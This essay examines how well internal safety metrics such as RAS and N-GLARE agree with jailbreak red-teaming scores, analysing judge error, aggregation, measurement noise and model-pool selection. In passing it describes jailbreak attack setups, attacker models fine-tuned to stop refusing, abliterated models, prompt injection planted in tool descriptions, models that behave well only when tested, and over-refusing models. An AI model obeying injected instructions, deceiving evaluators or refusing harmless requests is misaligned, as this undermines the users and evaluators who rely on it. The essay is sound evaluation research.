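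*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) examined whether tests that take less compute could predict the results of a strong automated red team. The red team combined six attack methods, tried 727 inputs for each of 300 harmful requests, and counted a success if any input worked. One such test sent each harmful request unmodified and judged the single answer. Across model families, this direct ASR had a rho of 0.94 and a tau of 0.83 with the full attack, so it put roughly one in twelve pairs in the wrong order.

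The result depended on the number of requests. Most models had a direct ASR below 5 percent, so with few requests the measured rate for a robust model is often exactly zero, which makes its rank erratic. A model with a true rate of 2 percent has a 55 percent chance of showing no failures in 30 requests, and one with a true rate of 1 percent has a 74 percent chance. With 300 requests, those chances fall to 0.2 and 5 percent. Beyer and colleagues found that direct prompting ranked models better than their other two proxies only when they used at least 50 requests. They expect the number needed to rise as models become more robust.

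### Ranks and thresholds

Most release policies depend on a model's level of risk, which rank correlations don't measure. Rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the ranks the same, so a proxy can agree perfectly with red teaming even if every model in the pool is unsafe.

For the same reason, a high coefficient can't justify a passing score. The last step in computing RAS applies an S-shaped curve, and Huang and colleagues chose its center. When they moved the center from its default of 0.75 to other values between 0.40 and 1.10, the ranking of the 18 variants stayed the same, but their scores changed by up to 20 points on average.

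Changing the center can change whether a model passes a threshold. After five rounds of removing refusal directions, the original Llama complied with 59 percent of harmful requests. Its RAS, calculated from the published cosines, is 54 with the default center, 17 with a center of 0.40 and 87 with a center of 1.10. A rule requiring a score of at least 50 would therefore pass the model with the default center or 1.10, but fail it with 0.40. The rank correlation gives no reason to prefer one center over another.

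To get a threshold, a researcher would have to fit a curve that predicts the ASR from the metric, apply it to new models and report the size of the errors. A developer could then estimate how high the metric must be for, say, 95 percent of such models to have an ASR below 10 percent. The threshold would depend on the attacks and the judge used to measure the ASR. Pearson's coefficient doesn't give a threshold either, because it doesn't specify which line the points follow.

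### Measurement error and the ceiling on agreement

Noise that can reorder the safest models also limits how well any metric can agree with red teaming. Psychologists treat an observed score as a true score plus random error, and define reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. The true score is only the average over many repetitions of the same measurement, so a perfectly reliable metric may still measure the wrong thing.

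Charles Spearman, the psychologist behind the rank coefficient, worked out how unreliability weakens a correlation. In the form that *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives, his attenuation formula is

r(X, Y) = r(true X, true Y) × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. Errors that are independent of each other and of the true scores don't change the covariance on average, but they increase the standard deviations, so the correlation shrinks. Since the true correlation can't exceed 1, the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities is a ceiling on the correlation researchers should expect to observe.

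The formula also shows how to estimate reliability. Two equally reliable measurements of the same true score should correlate at exactly that reliability, so one can measure twice and correlate the results. Lin and colleagues did something close to this when they compared N-GLARE's rankings across four jailbreak datasets, with an average rho of 0.715. Nobody has published a comparable figure for their red-team score, but suppose it is 0.8. The ceiling is then

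√(0.715 × 0.8) = 0.76.

Even if N-GLARE and red teaming measured exactly the same property, we should expect a correlation of only about 0.76 between them. Most of the gap between an observed correlation of 0.7 and a perfect 1 could therefore be noise, so 0.7 does not show that the metric misses half of what red teaming measures.

A correlation well above the ceiling would be more suspicious, because the metric would agree with red teaming better than the noise in the two measures should allow. This could happen by chance. With 36 independent models and a true value of 0.76, a sample rho of 0.88 would not be very surprising. Researchers may also have tried several versions of the metric and reported the one that agreed best.

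The metric and the red team may also share errors. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that error can inflate a correlation as well as weaken it, and that Spearman's formula applies only when the errors are uncorrelated. Suppose the metric and the red team use similar jailbreaks, and some models are unusually weak against those but not against others. Both scores would be too low for the same models. With the reliabilities above, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors would raise the observed correlation from 0.76 to 0.88. That increase would look like better evidence for the metric, but it would come entirely from the choice of prompts.

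Lin and colleagues describe N-GLARE's agreement with red teaming as nearly perfect within selected subsets of models. If that description is taken at face value, the metric agrees better with red teaming in those subsets than with itself when the attack data changes. Small subsets chosen after the fact could easily produce this result, and so could a reliability higher than 0.715.

The reliability could well be higher than 0.715, because that figure counts variation between attack datasets as error, which is right if N-GLARE is supposed to measure safety against jailbreaks in general. When Lin and colleagues varied the number of attack conversations instead, the average rho was 0.80. Using that as the reliability would put the ceiling at 0.80. If the scores from all four datasets were averaged, the Spearman-Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of a lengthened test, predicts a reliability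 of 0.91 and a ceiling of 0.85. The red-team score averages 21 protocols, so its reliability may also be above 0.8.

Corrections for measurement error are sensitive to the reliability estimate used. *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a meta-analysis of attractiveness ratings, found a correlation of 0.70 between ratings of static and moving images. Correcting it with a reliability of 0.73 gives 0.96, which suggests that ratings of the two formats measure nearly the same thing, but using another published reliability, 0.84, gives only 0.83.

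The number of models is a further problem. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* explains that a corrected correlation includes sampling error from both reliabilities and from the correlation itself. A single rho of 0.715 from ten models has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.94. The N-GLARE figure is an average over six pairs of datasets, so it is somewhat more precise, but all six use the same ten models. Spearman's formula was also meant for Pearson correlations, so applying it to ranks is an approximation. The 0.76 is best treated as a reason to ask for reliability data, not as a limit that real results must satisfy.

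### What agreement can refute and support

Psychologists call agreement between different measures of the same construct convergent evidence, and its absence is the most decisive result. Suppose a metric had a rho of only 0.2 with red teaming across 40 independent models. The confidence interval would run from −0.12 to 0.48. Dividing the upper end by the ceiling of 0.76 gives 0.64, so even a generous correction for noise would leave the metric well short of ranking models by the same property as the red-team score. With ten models, the upper end would be 0.74, close to the ceiling, so the same coefficient would be very weak evidence against the metric. A high coefficient from such a small study couldn't do much to support the metric either.

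How strongly a high correlation suggests that a metric measures safety depends on how likely that correlation would be if the metric did not. Suppose a reader gives a new metric a 20 percent chance of measuring safety and thinks that, if it does, a high correlation is 90 percent likely. If a metric that does not measure safety would still show a high correlation 30 percent of the time, seeing one raises the reader's estimate from 20 to 43 percent. If it would show one 80 percent of the time, for instance because almost any measure of a model's general quality would correlate just as well with red teaming results, the estimate rises only to 22 percent.

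Passing a test is stronger evidence for a metric when researchers fix the metric before they see the results, because the metric is then more likely to fail. Huang and colleagues froze the directions, layers and calibration before scoring their 18 test variants. RAS passed, which is a good reason to take it seriously as a predictor of the ASR on similar variants. It is weaker evidence that RAS measures safety, because a metric that tracked some other consequence of removing refusals could also have passed.

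## Whether the red-team score is itself a valid measure of safety

If RAS predicts the attack success rate, its usefulness depends on what the attack success rate measures. Researchers also tend to keep the version of a metric that agrees best with red teaming, so if the red team wrongly marks some models as unsafe, researchers will favor a metric that makes the same mistake.

### What an attack success rate estimates

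Chouldechova and colleagues compare an ASR to the survival rate in a clinical trial. If 65 percent of the patients on a new drug survive for three years, doctors care about that number mainly as an estimate of how other patients would fare. An ASR is likewise an estimate of the probability of success in some wider population of attacks. Statisticians call the unknown quantity the estimand. In jailbreaking, a threat model with three parts defines it:

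- a success criterion, which specifies the responses that count as undesirable
- a distribution of goals, meaning the harmful requests that attackers might bring
- the conditions, such as what attackers know, what they can access and how much they can spend

The testers also have to choose an aggregation rule, which combines the results of many tries into one result per goal. The judge is only a stand-in for the success criterion, as the list of prompts is for the distribution of goals.

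On this account, comparing two ASRs is meaningful if two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two estimands be worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. The second, measurement validity, requires that each ASR measure its estimand accurately.

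One of the paper's examples is a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation. Its inventors reported that it succeeded on 89 percent of requests against Llama-2-13B-Chat, compared with 31 percent for an older method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG spent 500 steps optimizing a string of characters to add to each request, and the model then answered once. For Generation Exploitation, the model answered each request 392 times, eight times under each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the answer to be judged. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98 percent. The two percentages therefore estimate different quantities and don't show which attack is better.

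Chouldechova and colleagues also gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 160 requests 50 times each, at a high temperature and without any jailbreak. The ASR was 83 percent. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, which used a slightly different judge, the best one reached 88 percent against the same model.

Those 160 requests are supposed to violate AI developers' usage policies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers found only one that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied. A model that answers the others gets a worse red-team score without being any less safe, and an internal metric that correctly ignored those answers would agree less with the red-team ranking.

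### A fixed attacker and a more capable target

The attacker's skill is part of the threat model, and it affects the score a great deal. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack other language models. They fine-tuned 22 attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples to stop them refusing to take part, then ran more than 600 pairings of these attackers with 29 targets. They used four attack methods in which the attacker writes a prompt, reads the reply and tries again. Each attacker tried to get the target to comply with 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. An attack succeeded if any of up to 25 tries did, and the researchers kept the highest ASR among the methods for each pair.

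They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Call the attacker's score a and the target's score t, both between 0 and 1, and let logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). For each target, they fitted the line

logit(ASR) = k(logit(a) − logit(t)) + b.

The difference in brackets is the capability gap. For the median line, which leaves out a few early Llama models that fitted badly, k is 1.73 and b is −0.79. An attacker therefore breaks an equally capable target on 31 percent of requests. The formula gives these ASRs for two fixed attackers, one about as capable as the strongest in the study and one with the score of 0.898 that the researchers assume for a human red-teamer:

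| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Attacker at 0.62 | Attacker at 0.898 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 68% | 98% |
| 0.62 | 31% | 89% |
| 0.80 | 9% | 64% |
| 0.90 | 2% | 30% |

All four targets are on the same line, so they differ only in capability, yet a fixed attacker makes the more capable ones look much safer. That attacker would have more trouble with them, but the 9 percent is a poor guide to what a better attacker could do to the same model. Using a better attacker would not fix the ranking either, because it would raise every ASR and leave the order unchanged.

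Safeguards affect b, the term in the formula that doesn't depend on the gap. Suppose a model with a score of 0.40 has strong safeguards and a b of −1.8, while a model with a score of 0.80 has the median b of −0.79. Against the attacker at 0.62, the first model's ASR is 44 percent and the second's is 9 percent. Against attackers that match each model's own capability, the ASRs are 14 and 31 percent, which reverses the ranking. Which ranking matters depends on which attackers the developer is worried about, and a single red-team score can't give both.

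The evidence for this pattern is correlational, and capability may partly stand in for better safety training in newer models. Safety training can also make a model depart from the pattern. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their exam scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to a tendency to over-refuse and, in one case, to adversarial training. But across the other 25 targets, a curve based on capability alone fit the highest ASR that any attacker achieved with an R² of 0.83. A metric that tracked capability would therefore agree well with a red-team score based on that ASR.

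### Judges that err more on some models than on others

Suppose attacks on a model truly succeed with probability α. The judge catches a share TPR of the real successes (its true positive rate) and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures (its false positive rate). For a single try per request, the expected ASR is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If TPR and FPR don't vary between models, and TPR is larger than FPR, the expected ASR rises with α. A judge can therefore be quite inaccurate and still rank the models correctly on average, although it shrinks the differences between them, which makes noise more likely to change their order. A judge whose error rates differ between models is a more serious problem for rank correlations.

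Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both, yet the expected ASRs are 46 and 60 percent. The formula implies that the judge correctly flags 76 percent of successes and wrongly flags 16 percent of failures on the first system, compared with 90 and 30 percent on the second. With those rates, the second system could be safer by up to 23 percentage points and still look worse. They also cite a real case in which a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64 and 36 percent.

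*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task caught 97 percent of the responses that people had labeled harmful, and 84 percent of those it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models caught 65, 17 and 6 percent. People had labeled about 45 percent of all the responses harmful, and Gao's figures imply that the classifier would have flagged 53 percent and the chat models 36, 8 and 3 percent. The chat models had at most seven billion parameters, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger judges may do much better.

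*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports the most pessimistic result. Of 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, human labelers agreed with the judge on only 1,437. The paper also tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each attack and model. They often did little better than chance. On answers to plain requests, for example, the HarmBench judge was right 45 percent of the time for one model and 58 percent for another.

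"Coin flip" overstates how bad judges are in ordinary use, because one judge had already flagged every response in this sample, rightly or wrongly. A similar judge would flag nearly all of them and so be right half the time. If 900 of 1,000 responses are obvious refusals, a judge that gets all the refusals right and guesses on the other 100 is 95 percent accurate. Easy cases also limit what we can learn from the more reassuring figures in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), where two judges agreed on 92 to 95 percent of one model's responses. Each judge rated at least 93 percent of those responses harmless, so high agreement was almost guaranteed. The ASR depends on the hard cases, where judges seem to be weak.

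The effect on rankings is milder than these error rates suggest. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026), one judge model scored six models' responses under 12 wordings of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses marked harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent across wordings. The average Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings was still 0.89, so switching from one wording to another reversed the order of roughly one pair of models in 18. When Zhang also varied the judge model, tau fell to 0.74, or about one pair in eight. DeepSeek V3 always ranked least safe, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places depending on the wording.

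Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, found the same pattern with 13 open models. They paired the prompts from each of five safety benchmarks with the scoring methods from all five. Changing the scoring method moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (median standard deviation 0.155 versus 0.099). Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest models throughout, and two models with deliberately weakened refusals stayed among the four least safe. A model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 places. Huang and colleagues also tested RAS on modified open models, so where RAS and the ASR disagree about the middle of the ranking, the error may come from the judge.

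### Averages, worst cases and repeated tries

Testers who run several attacks have to combine the results, and the way they do it can change which model looks safest. Here are three invented models and four attacks:

| Model | Role-play | Translation | Added suffix | Persuasion | Mean ASR | Worst attack | Any attack works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2% | 2% | 60% | 16.5% | 60% | 62% |
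| B | 20% | 25% | 15% | 20% | 20% | 25% | 59% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 32.5% | 40% | 79% |

The last column is the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds, assuming that the attacks succeed independently. The mean ranks the models A, B, C from safest to least safe, the worst attack ranks them B, C, A, and the last column ranks them B, A, C. An internal metric that ranked the models A, B, C would have a Spearman's rho of 1, −0.5 or 0.5, depending only on which of these three measures it was compared with.

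Repeated tries can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model always complies with 12 percent of harmful requests and always refuses the rest, while another has a 10 percent chance of complying with any harmful request on each try. With one try per request, the second model looks slightly safer. With 25 tries, the first model's ASR is still 12 percent, but the second's rises to 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 percent.

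Real models can behave more like the second one. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 50 plain harmful requests. After one try per request, the ASR was zero under all three judges. After 100 tries, it was 100, 80 and 50 percent. The 100 percent came from a judge that checks only for refusal phrases, and some of the responses it counted as successes were incoherent. An informal manual check put the ASR at about 42 percent.

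Researchers have studied how these choices reorder attacks more than how they reorder models. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes two attack methods whose ranking reverses between one try and 15. It argues that success over many tries is the better measure of real risk, because attackers can automate their attempts. In *Fair ASR* (2026), an attack that makes random changes to the prompt ties with a more elaborate one at 30 tries and beats it at 50. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) found that the share of requests on which an attack succeeded was 18 to 33 percentage points higher with all its settings combined than with its best single setting.

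Averaging over many attacks seems to make the order of models more stable. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three models, and the mean ASR ranked Llama 2 safest, Qwen3 next and Vicuna last under all three judges. A single attack was less reliable. With the PAIR attack, Llama 2 was the safest model according to one judge and the least safe according to another. Three models are very few, but the result favors criteria like the one Lin and colleagues used for N-GLARE, which averages over 21 protocols. An average can still hide a single attack that works, which is the weakness given in the table.

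Studies of safety proxies have used quite different criteria. Huang and colleagues checked RAS against compliance with plain requests, while Beyer and colleagues counted a success if any of 727 inputs worked. A proxy's good agreement with one criterion is therefore weak evidence that it agrees with another.

### What resistance to jailbreaks leaves out

Even with a perfect judge and a sensible aggregation rule, the red-team score would only measure how well a model resists producing harmful text when someone asks for it. A model that refused every request, harmless or not, would get a perfect score. Other failures that people usually associate with AI safety may not affect the score.

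A red-team score can miss deception. A model could refuse every request in HarmBench and still mislead its users about ordinary matters, or behave well only when it detects a test. Deception can also make a model score as less safe than it is. Schwinn and colleagues cite work on models that respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are deliberately false. A judge may count these answers as successful attacks, although the attacker has learned nothing useful.

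Agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks, can also cause harm when their user is innocent, because an attacker can plant instructions in material the agent reads. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by putting identical malicious text either in a tool's output or in its description. Gemini-3-Flash carried out the attacker's goal 8.8 percent of the time when the text was in the output and 74.6 percent when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9 and 6.8 percent. The two placements ranked 35 of the 78 pairs of models in opposite orders, so the rankings agreed not much more than they would by chance. If moving the same text can change the ranking this much, there is little reason to assume that a ranking by refusal of harmful requests would carry over to agents.

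Red teaming also tends to miss misuse through requests that look harmless. Testers start from a list of recognizably harmful requests, and the judge checks each response against one of them. Some attacks, including one of the four that Panfilov and colleagues used, split a harmful request over several turns of a conversation. But someone who spreads a dozen innocent-looking questions over separate conversations, or over several models, never makes a request that belongs on the list, and each answer may be acceptable on its own. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes further attacks that need no harmful request, such as poisoning a model's training data or extracting private information from it.

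In most of the studies discussed here, "safety" means something like refusing recognizably harmful requests under named attacks, as scored by a particular judge.

### What a flawed criterion can still support

A defender of internal metrics can accept all this and reply that a narrow claim needs only a narrow criterion. For RAS, the claim might be that, among modified versions of three open models, those with higher scores usually comply with fewer of the plain harmful requests in HEx-PHI, as scored by one language-model judge. The reported correlation directly supports that claim. Khan and Hadfield-Menell similarly recommend limiting each claim about safety benchmarks to what the evidence for its validity covers.

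Some comparisons also hold even when the judge is poor. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how many refusals are due to a guardrail, compared attack success rates on the same prompts under two conditions. The rates fell when a stricter judge rescored the stored responses, but the direction of the difference between conditions stayed the same for every combination of model and attack.

That design compares each model with itself, so a judge's consistent errors in reading one model's style largely cancel out. They don't cancel out when researchers rank different models to validate an internal metric. Even the narrow claim about refusal therefore needs evidence that the judge errs about equally often on all the models in the ranking. Researchers could get this evidence by having people label a sample of responses from each model, including some that the judge marked as safe.

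## Which models were compared: restricted and widened ranges

The same metric can agree closely with red teaming in one pool of models and poorly in another. A similar problem arises in university admissions. Hunter, Schmidt and Le point out in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* that researchers can check how well the Graduate Record Examination predicts success in graduate school only by following admitted students. Those students mostly have high scores, so their scores vary less than applicants' do, and the correlation with later success is lower. Psychologists call this range restriction.

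### Narrower pools

Suppose a metric X has a Pearson correlation of r with a red-team score Y across a broad pool of models, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The best straight line for predicting Y from X accounts for r² of the variance in Y and leaves 1 − r² unexplained. Now keep only some of the models, choosing them by X, so that the standard deviation of X shrinks to u. The line and the scatter around it stay the same, but the line now accounts for only u²r² of variance. The correlation in the smaller pool is therefore

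r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

Personnel psychologists call this Thorndike's Case 2 formula. If r is 0.9 and the remaining models vary half as much as the full pool, r′ is 0.45/√0.3925, or 0.72. If they vary 0.3 times as much, r′ is 0.53. If the metric's scores follow a normal distribution, keeping the safest half by the metric gives a u of 0.60 and lowers the correlation from 0.9 to 0.78. Keeping the safest tenth gives a u of 0.41 and lowers it to 0.65.

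The metric is the same in all of these pools, but a developer who reads about a correlation of 0.9 and then uses the metric to choose among ten release candidates, all with full safety training, should expect much weaker agreement. If both measures are roughly normal, a fall in correlation from 0.9 to 0.53 raises the share of model pairs in the wrong order from about 14 to 32 percent.

### When to correct for a narrow pool

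The formula also works in reverse, with 1/u in place of u. Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.5 with red teaming across 20 well-trained models that vary 0.3 times as much as models in general. The corrected correlation is 0.89, but a u of 0.5 would give only 0.76. The correction adds no information about the missing models, though a researcher with a disappointing raw result may be tempted to use it. The 95 percent interval around the original 0.5 runs from 0.07 to 0.77, and correcting its ends with a u of 0.3 gives 0.24 to 0.97.

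Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, say Case 2 is appropriate when the cases were selected directly on the variable in question, that variable's standard deviation in the unrestricted group is known, and the relationship is a straight line. The derivation above also assumes that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. Attack success rates often violate the straight-line and equal-scatter conditions, because they can't fall below zero and many safe models have rates just above zero.

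The formula is also meant for Pearson's coefficient. Ten models always have the ranks 1 to 10, however similar they are, so the spread of their ranks doesn't narrow and can't be used to compute u. To find out how Spearman's rho would change, one has to simulate it or measure it in a wider pool of models.

Selection on the metric itself is probably rare. Researchers tend to pick models because they are popular, recent or small enough to run, and these traits may be related to safety. Hunter and colleagues call this indirect restriction and show that the Case 2 correction then corrects too little. With the reliabilities used earlier, 0.715 for the metric and 0.8 for the red-team score, the correlation across the full pool would be 0.76 if both measured exactly the same property. If the spread of the models' true scores halved while the errors stayed the same size, the reliabilities would fall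 to 0.39 and 0.50, and the correlation would fall to 0.44. The spread of the metric's observed scores would fall only to 0.68 of its original value, because errors make up part of it. Putting 0.68 into the reversed formula gives a corrected correlation of 0.58, well short of 0.76.

Personnel psychology has had trouble with such corrections despite having far more data. In 2006, Hunter and colleagues estimated that earlier meta-analyses had underestimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance by about 25 percent. In 2022, Paul Sackett and his coauthors argued that the field had systematically corrected too much. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the revised estimates as often quite different from the old ones. The revision also changed which predictor looked best. Structured interviews,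 rather than cognitive ability, may be the strongest predictor, according to *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists.

Researchers also disagree about whether to correct for range restriction at all. Carretta and Ree describe an objection from research on pilot selection: airlines always screen people on background and experience before testing them, so the uncorrected correlation is usually more accurate. They reply that the right comparison group is the applicants who turn up for testing rather than the general population. For safety metrics, the equivalent group is the models on which someone will use the metric. If a developer will use it only on models with full safety training, a correlation measured on such models needs no correction, and one measured on a wider pool is too high.

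### Adding models without safeguards

Researchers can also widen a range, which Carretta and Ree call range enhancement. They warn that comparing extreme groups while leaving out the middle may inflate a correlation. Safety researchers often widen the range by adding "stripped" models with deliberately weakened safeguards, such as uncensored and abliterated ones.

Suppose a share p of the pool is stripped and the rest are ordinary. Within each group, both measures have a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with each other. The stripped models score lower by d standard deviations on both. The difference between the groups then adds p(1 − p)d² to the covariance and to each variance, so the correlation across the whole pool is

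r = p(1 − p)d² / (1 + p(1 − p)d²).

With a quarter of the models stripped and a gap of three standard deviations, Pearson's r is 1.69/2.69, or 0.63, and Spearman's rho would be about 0.53. With half the models stripped and a gap of five standard deviations, Pearson's r is 0.86. Yet in both pools the metric ranks the ordinary models at random, so it is useless for choosing among them.

Thorndike's formula does not recover the correlation among the ordinary models in such a pool. In the example with r = 0.63, the standard deviation within each group is 0.61 of the pooled one, so the formula predicts a correlation of 0.44, but the actual value is zero. The formula assumes that one straight line describes the whole pool, whereas here the pooled correlation comes only from the difference between the two groups' averages.

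Telling the groups apart is still useful. Psychologists often check a new test on groups already known to differ, and a safety metric that can't distinguish an abliterated model from the original has clearly failed. A website that hosts models may need nothing more to flag uncensored uploads. Grading ordinary models is harder because they differ less, and it may also depend on different properties. Abliteration weakens the refusal direction inside a model, and RAS measures alignment with a refusal direction, so an abliterated model is almost certain to have a low RAS. Two ordinary models may differ because one saw more varied attacks in training, which wouldn't necessarily change their RAS.

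The Gemma result for RAS shows how little a pool with two such groups can establish. Going by their names, three of the six test variants are ordinary fine-tunes and three are stripped. Suppose a metric always ranked the ordinary ones as safer but ordered the models within each group at random. It would correctly order all nine pairs that mix the groups and, on average, half of the other six, for a total of 12 out of 15. Its average Spearman's rho would be 0.771. Huang and colleagues report exactly these two figures, along with a Pearson coefficient of 0.994.

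Six Gemma models are too few to tell whether RAS orders models within the groups at random or fairly well, which is also why the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 1. The Qwen test set has the same three-and-three split, and RAS got 14 of its 15 pairs right. Across the two families, a metric that sorted models into the right groups but ordered them randomly within each group would get at least 26 of the 30 pairs right about 22 percent of the time.

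The models that Huang and colleagues used as references and for calibration give a better view, because the paper prints their scores. Within each family, the raw alignment score ranks models just as RAS does. Dividing the 20 models into ten ordinary and ten stripped ones, again by name, gives these counts of correctly ordered pairs:

| Pairs compared | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
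| One ordinary, one stripped | 16 of 16 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 34 of 34 |
| Both ordinary | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 10 of 12 |
| Both stripped | 2 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 12 |

RAS puts 88 percent of all pairs in the right order, but only 71 percent when the mixed pairs are excluded. It orders 10 of the 12 pairs of ordinary models correctly, which suggests that it does more than detect tampering. That result may overstate its accuracy, since Huang and colleagues chose the layers partly for how well they separated calibration models. Its ordering of the stripped models is not much better than chance.

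### Outliers and close pairs in text evaluation

Researchers who evaluate machine translation met the same problem years earlier. They use automatic metrics as cheap substitutes for human ratings and justify this by correlating the two across translation systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reexamined the results of a 2019 competition. Twenty-two systems translated English to German, and two were far worse than the rest. Across all 22, a metric called YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the source text, had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with human ratings. Removing the two worst systems lowered that correlation to −0.01 and lowered the correlation for BLEU, the field's standard metric, from 0.97 to 0.81.

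An outlier can also make a metric look worse than it is. For English to Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one poor system, and its correlation was −0.77. Without that system, the correlation was 0.13. Leaving out the system would hide a serious error, so Mathur and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation both with and without outliers. They identify outliers only from the human ratings, because removing every system on which the metric and the raters disagreed would delete the evidence against the metric.

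Their rule for finding outliers measures how far each system's rating s lies from the median rating, in units of

MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|),

and discards systems more than 2.5 units away. Medians are useful here because one or two extreme systems barely affect them. The rule would not work as well for a pool in which a quarter of the models are stripped. In the example with a gap of three standard deviations, a typical stripped model is only about 1.7 units below the median, so the rule would keep it. A group that large needs a separate analysis.

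Even without outliers, a pool may contain many pairs that are easy to order. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) examined ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words it shares with one written by a person. On two datasets, with 16 and 25 summarization systems, ROUGE had a Kendall's tau of 0.45 and 0.73 with human judgments. But published papers typically reported an improvement of about half a ROUGE point over earlier systems. Among pairs of systems that differed by no more than that, tau fell to 0.08 and 0.0, so ROUGE picked the better system hardly more often than chance would.

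BERTScore, a stronger metric, fell less than ROUGE, from 0.77 on all pairs in the smaller dataset to 0.42 on the closest fifth. A drop as large as ROUGE's is therefore not inevitable, and comparing close pairs shows the difference between the two metrics more clearly than the usual coefficient does.

Both papers urge caution about small sets of similar systems. A fifth of the pairs in the smaller dataset is only 24 pairs, and Deutsch and colleagues note that there may be too few human judgments to tell similar systems apart. Mathur and colleagues computed correlations for groups of four neighboring systems. BLEU agreed perfectly with human ratings on the German-to-English systems ranked second to fifth, but replacing the fifth system with the first changed the correlation to −1. They concluded that they didn't have enough data to say whether metrics become less reliable for strong systems.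 If a safety metric agrees poorly with red teaming on five excellent models, that may likewise be because of noise, partly in the red-team scores.

Researchers could easily adopt the remedy that Deutsch and colleagues propose, which is to report the agreement for all pairs of models and then separately for pairs whose metric scores differ by small, medium and large amounts. A developer choosing between two candidates could then look up the error rate for a score difference like theirs. To make the rate for small differences precise enough to use, researchers would need a larger number of well-trained models and more attacks on each.

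### Subsets chosen for their agreement

Researchers may also report agreement within subsets of a pool. This is informative if they define the subsets beforehand, for example by developer or release date, and report all of them, but it means very little if they choose the subsets because the two rankings agree in them.

With 36 models, there are about 1.9 million possible subsets of six. A metric unrelated to red teaming would still rank the models in the same order as red teaming in about 2,700 of those subsets. A typical pair of unrelated rankings has as many as nine models in exactly the same order. Someone could plot the ranks of those nine along a perfect diagonal and report a tiny p-value, but it would be meaningless because the calculation doesn't account for how the models were selected.

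Lin and colleagues describe N-GLARE's agreement as near-perfect within "focused model subsets". They plot six groups, which they call model families, but don't say how they chose them. A caption for the layered subsets refers to agreement "across all τ thresholds", which could mean that they sorted models by how well the rankings agreed. The groups could also be real families, but then agreement within one developer's models might reflect only differences in model size.

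A narrow group of models normally shows weaker agreement than the full pool, because its models are more alike. Lin and colleagues instead report that agreement decreases mildly as the pool grows. This could happen if N-GLARE's scores are comparable within a family but not between families. It would also happen if the researchers chose the subsets because they showed high agreement.

The N-GLARE paper's appendix allows a rough check because it lists an overall safety score for each model and the two ratios behind its N-GLARE score. Ranking 35 of the models by the average of their two ratios and comparing that with their ranking by safety score gives a Spearman's rho of about 0.12, with a 95 percent interval from −0.23 to 0.43 if the models were independent. A rho of 0.12 corresponds to the two rankings ordering about 46 percent of model pairs differently. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct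 has the lowest average ratio of the 35 but the third-highest safety score.

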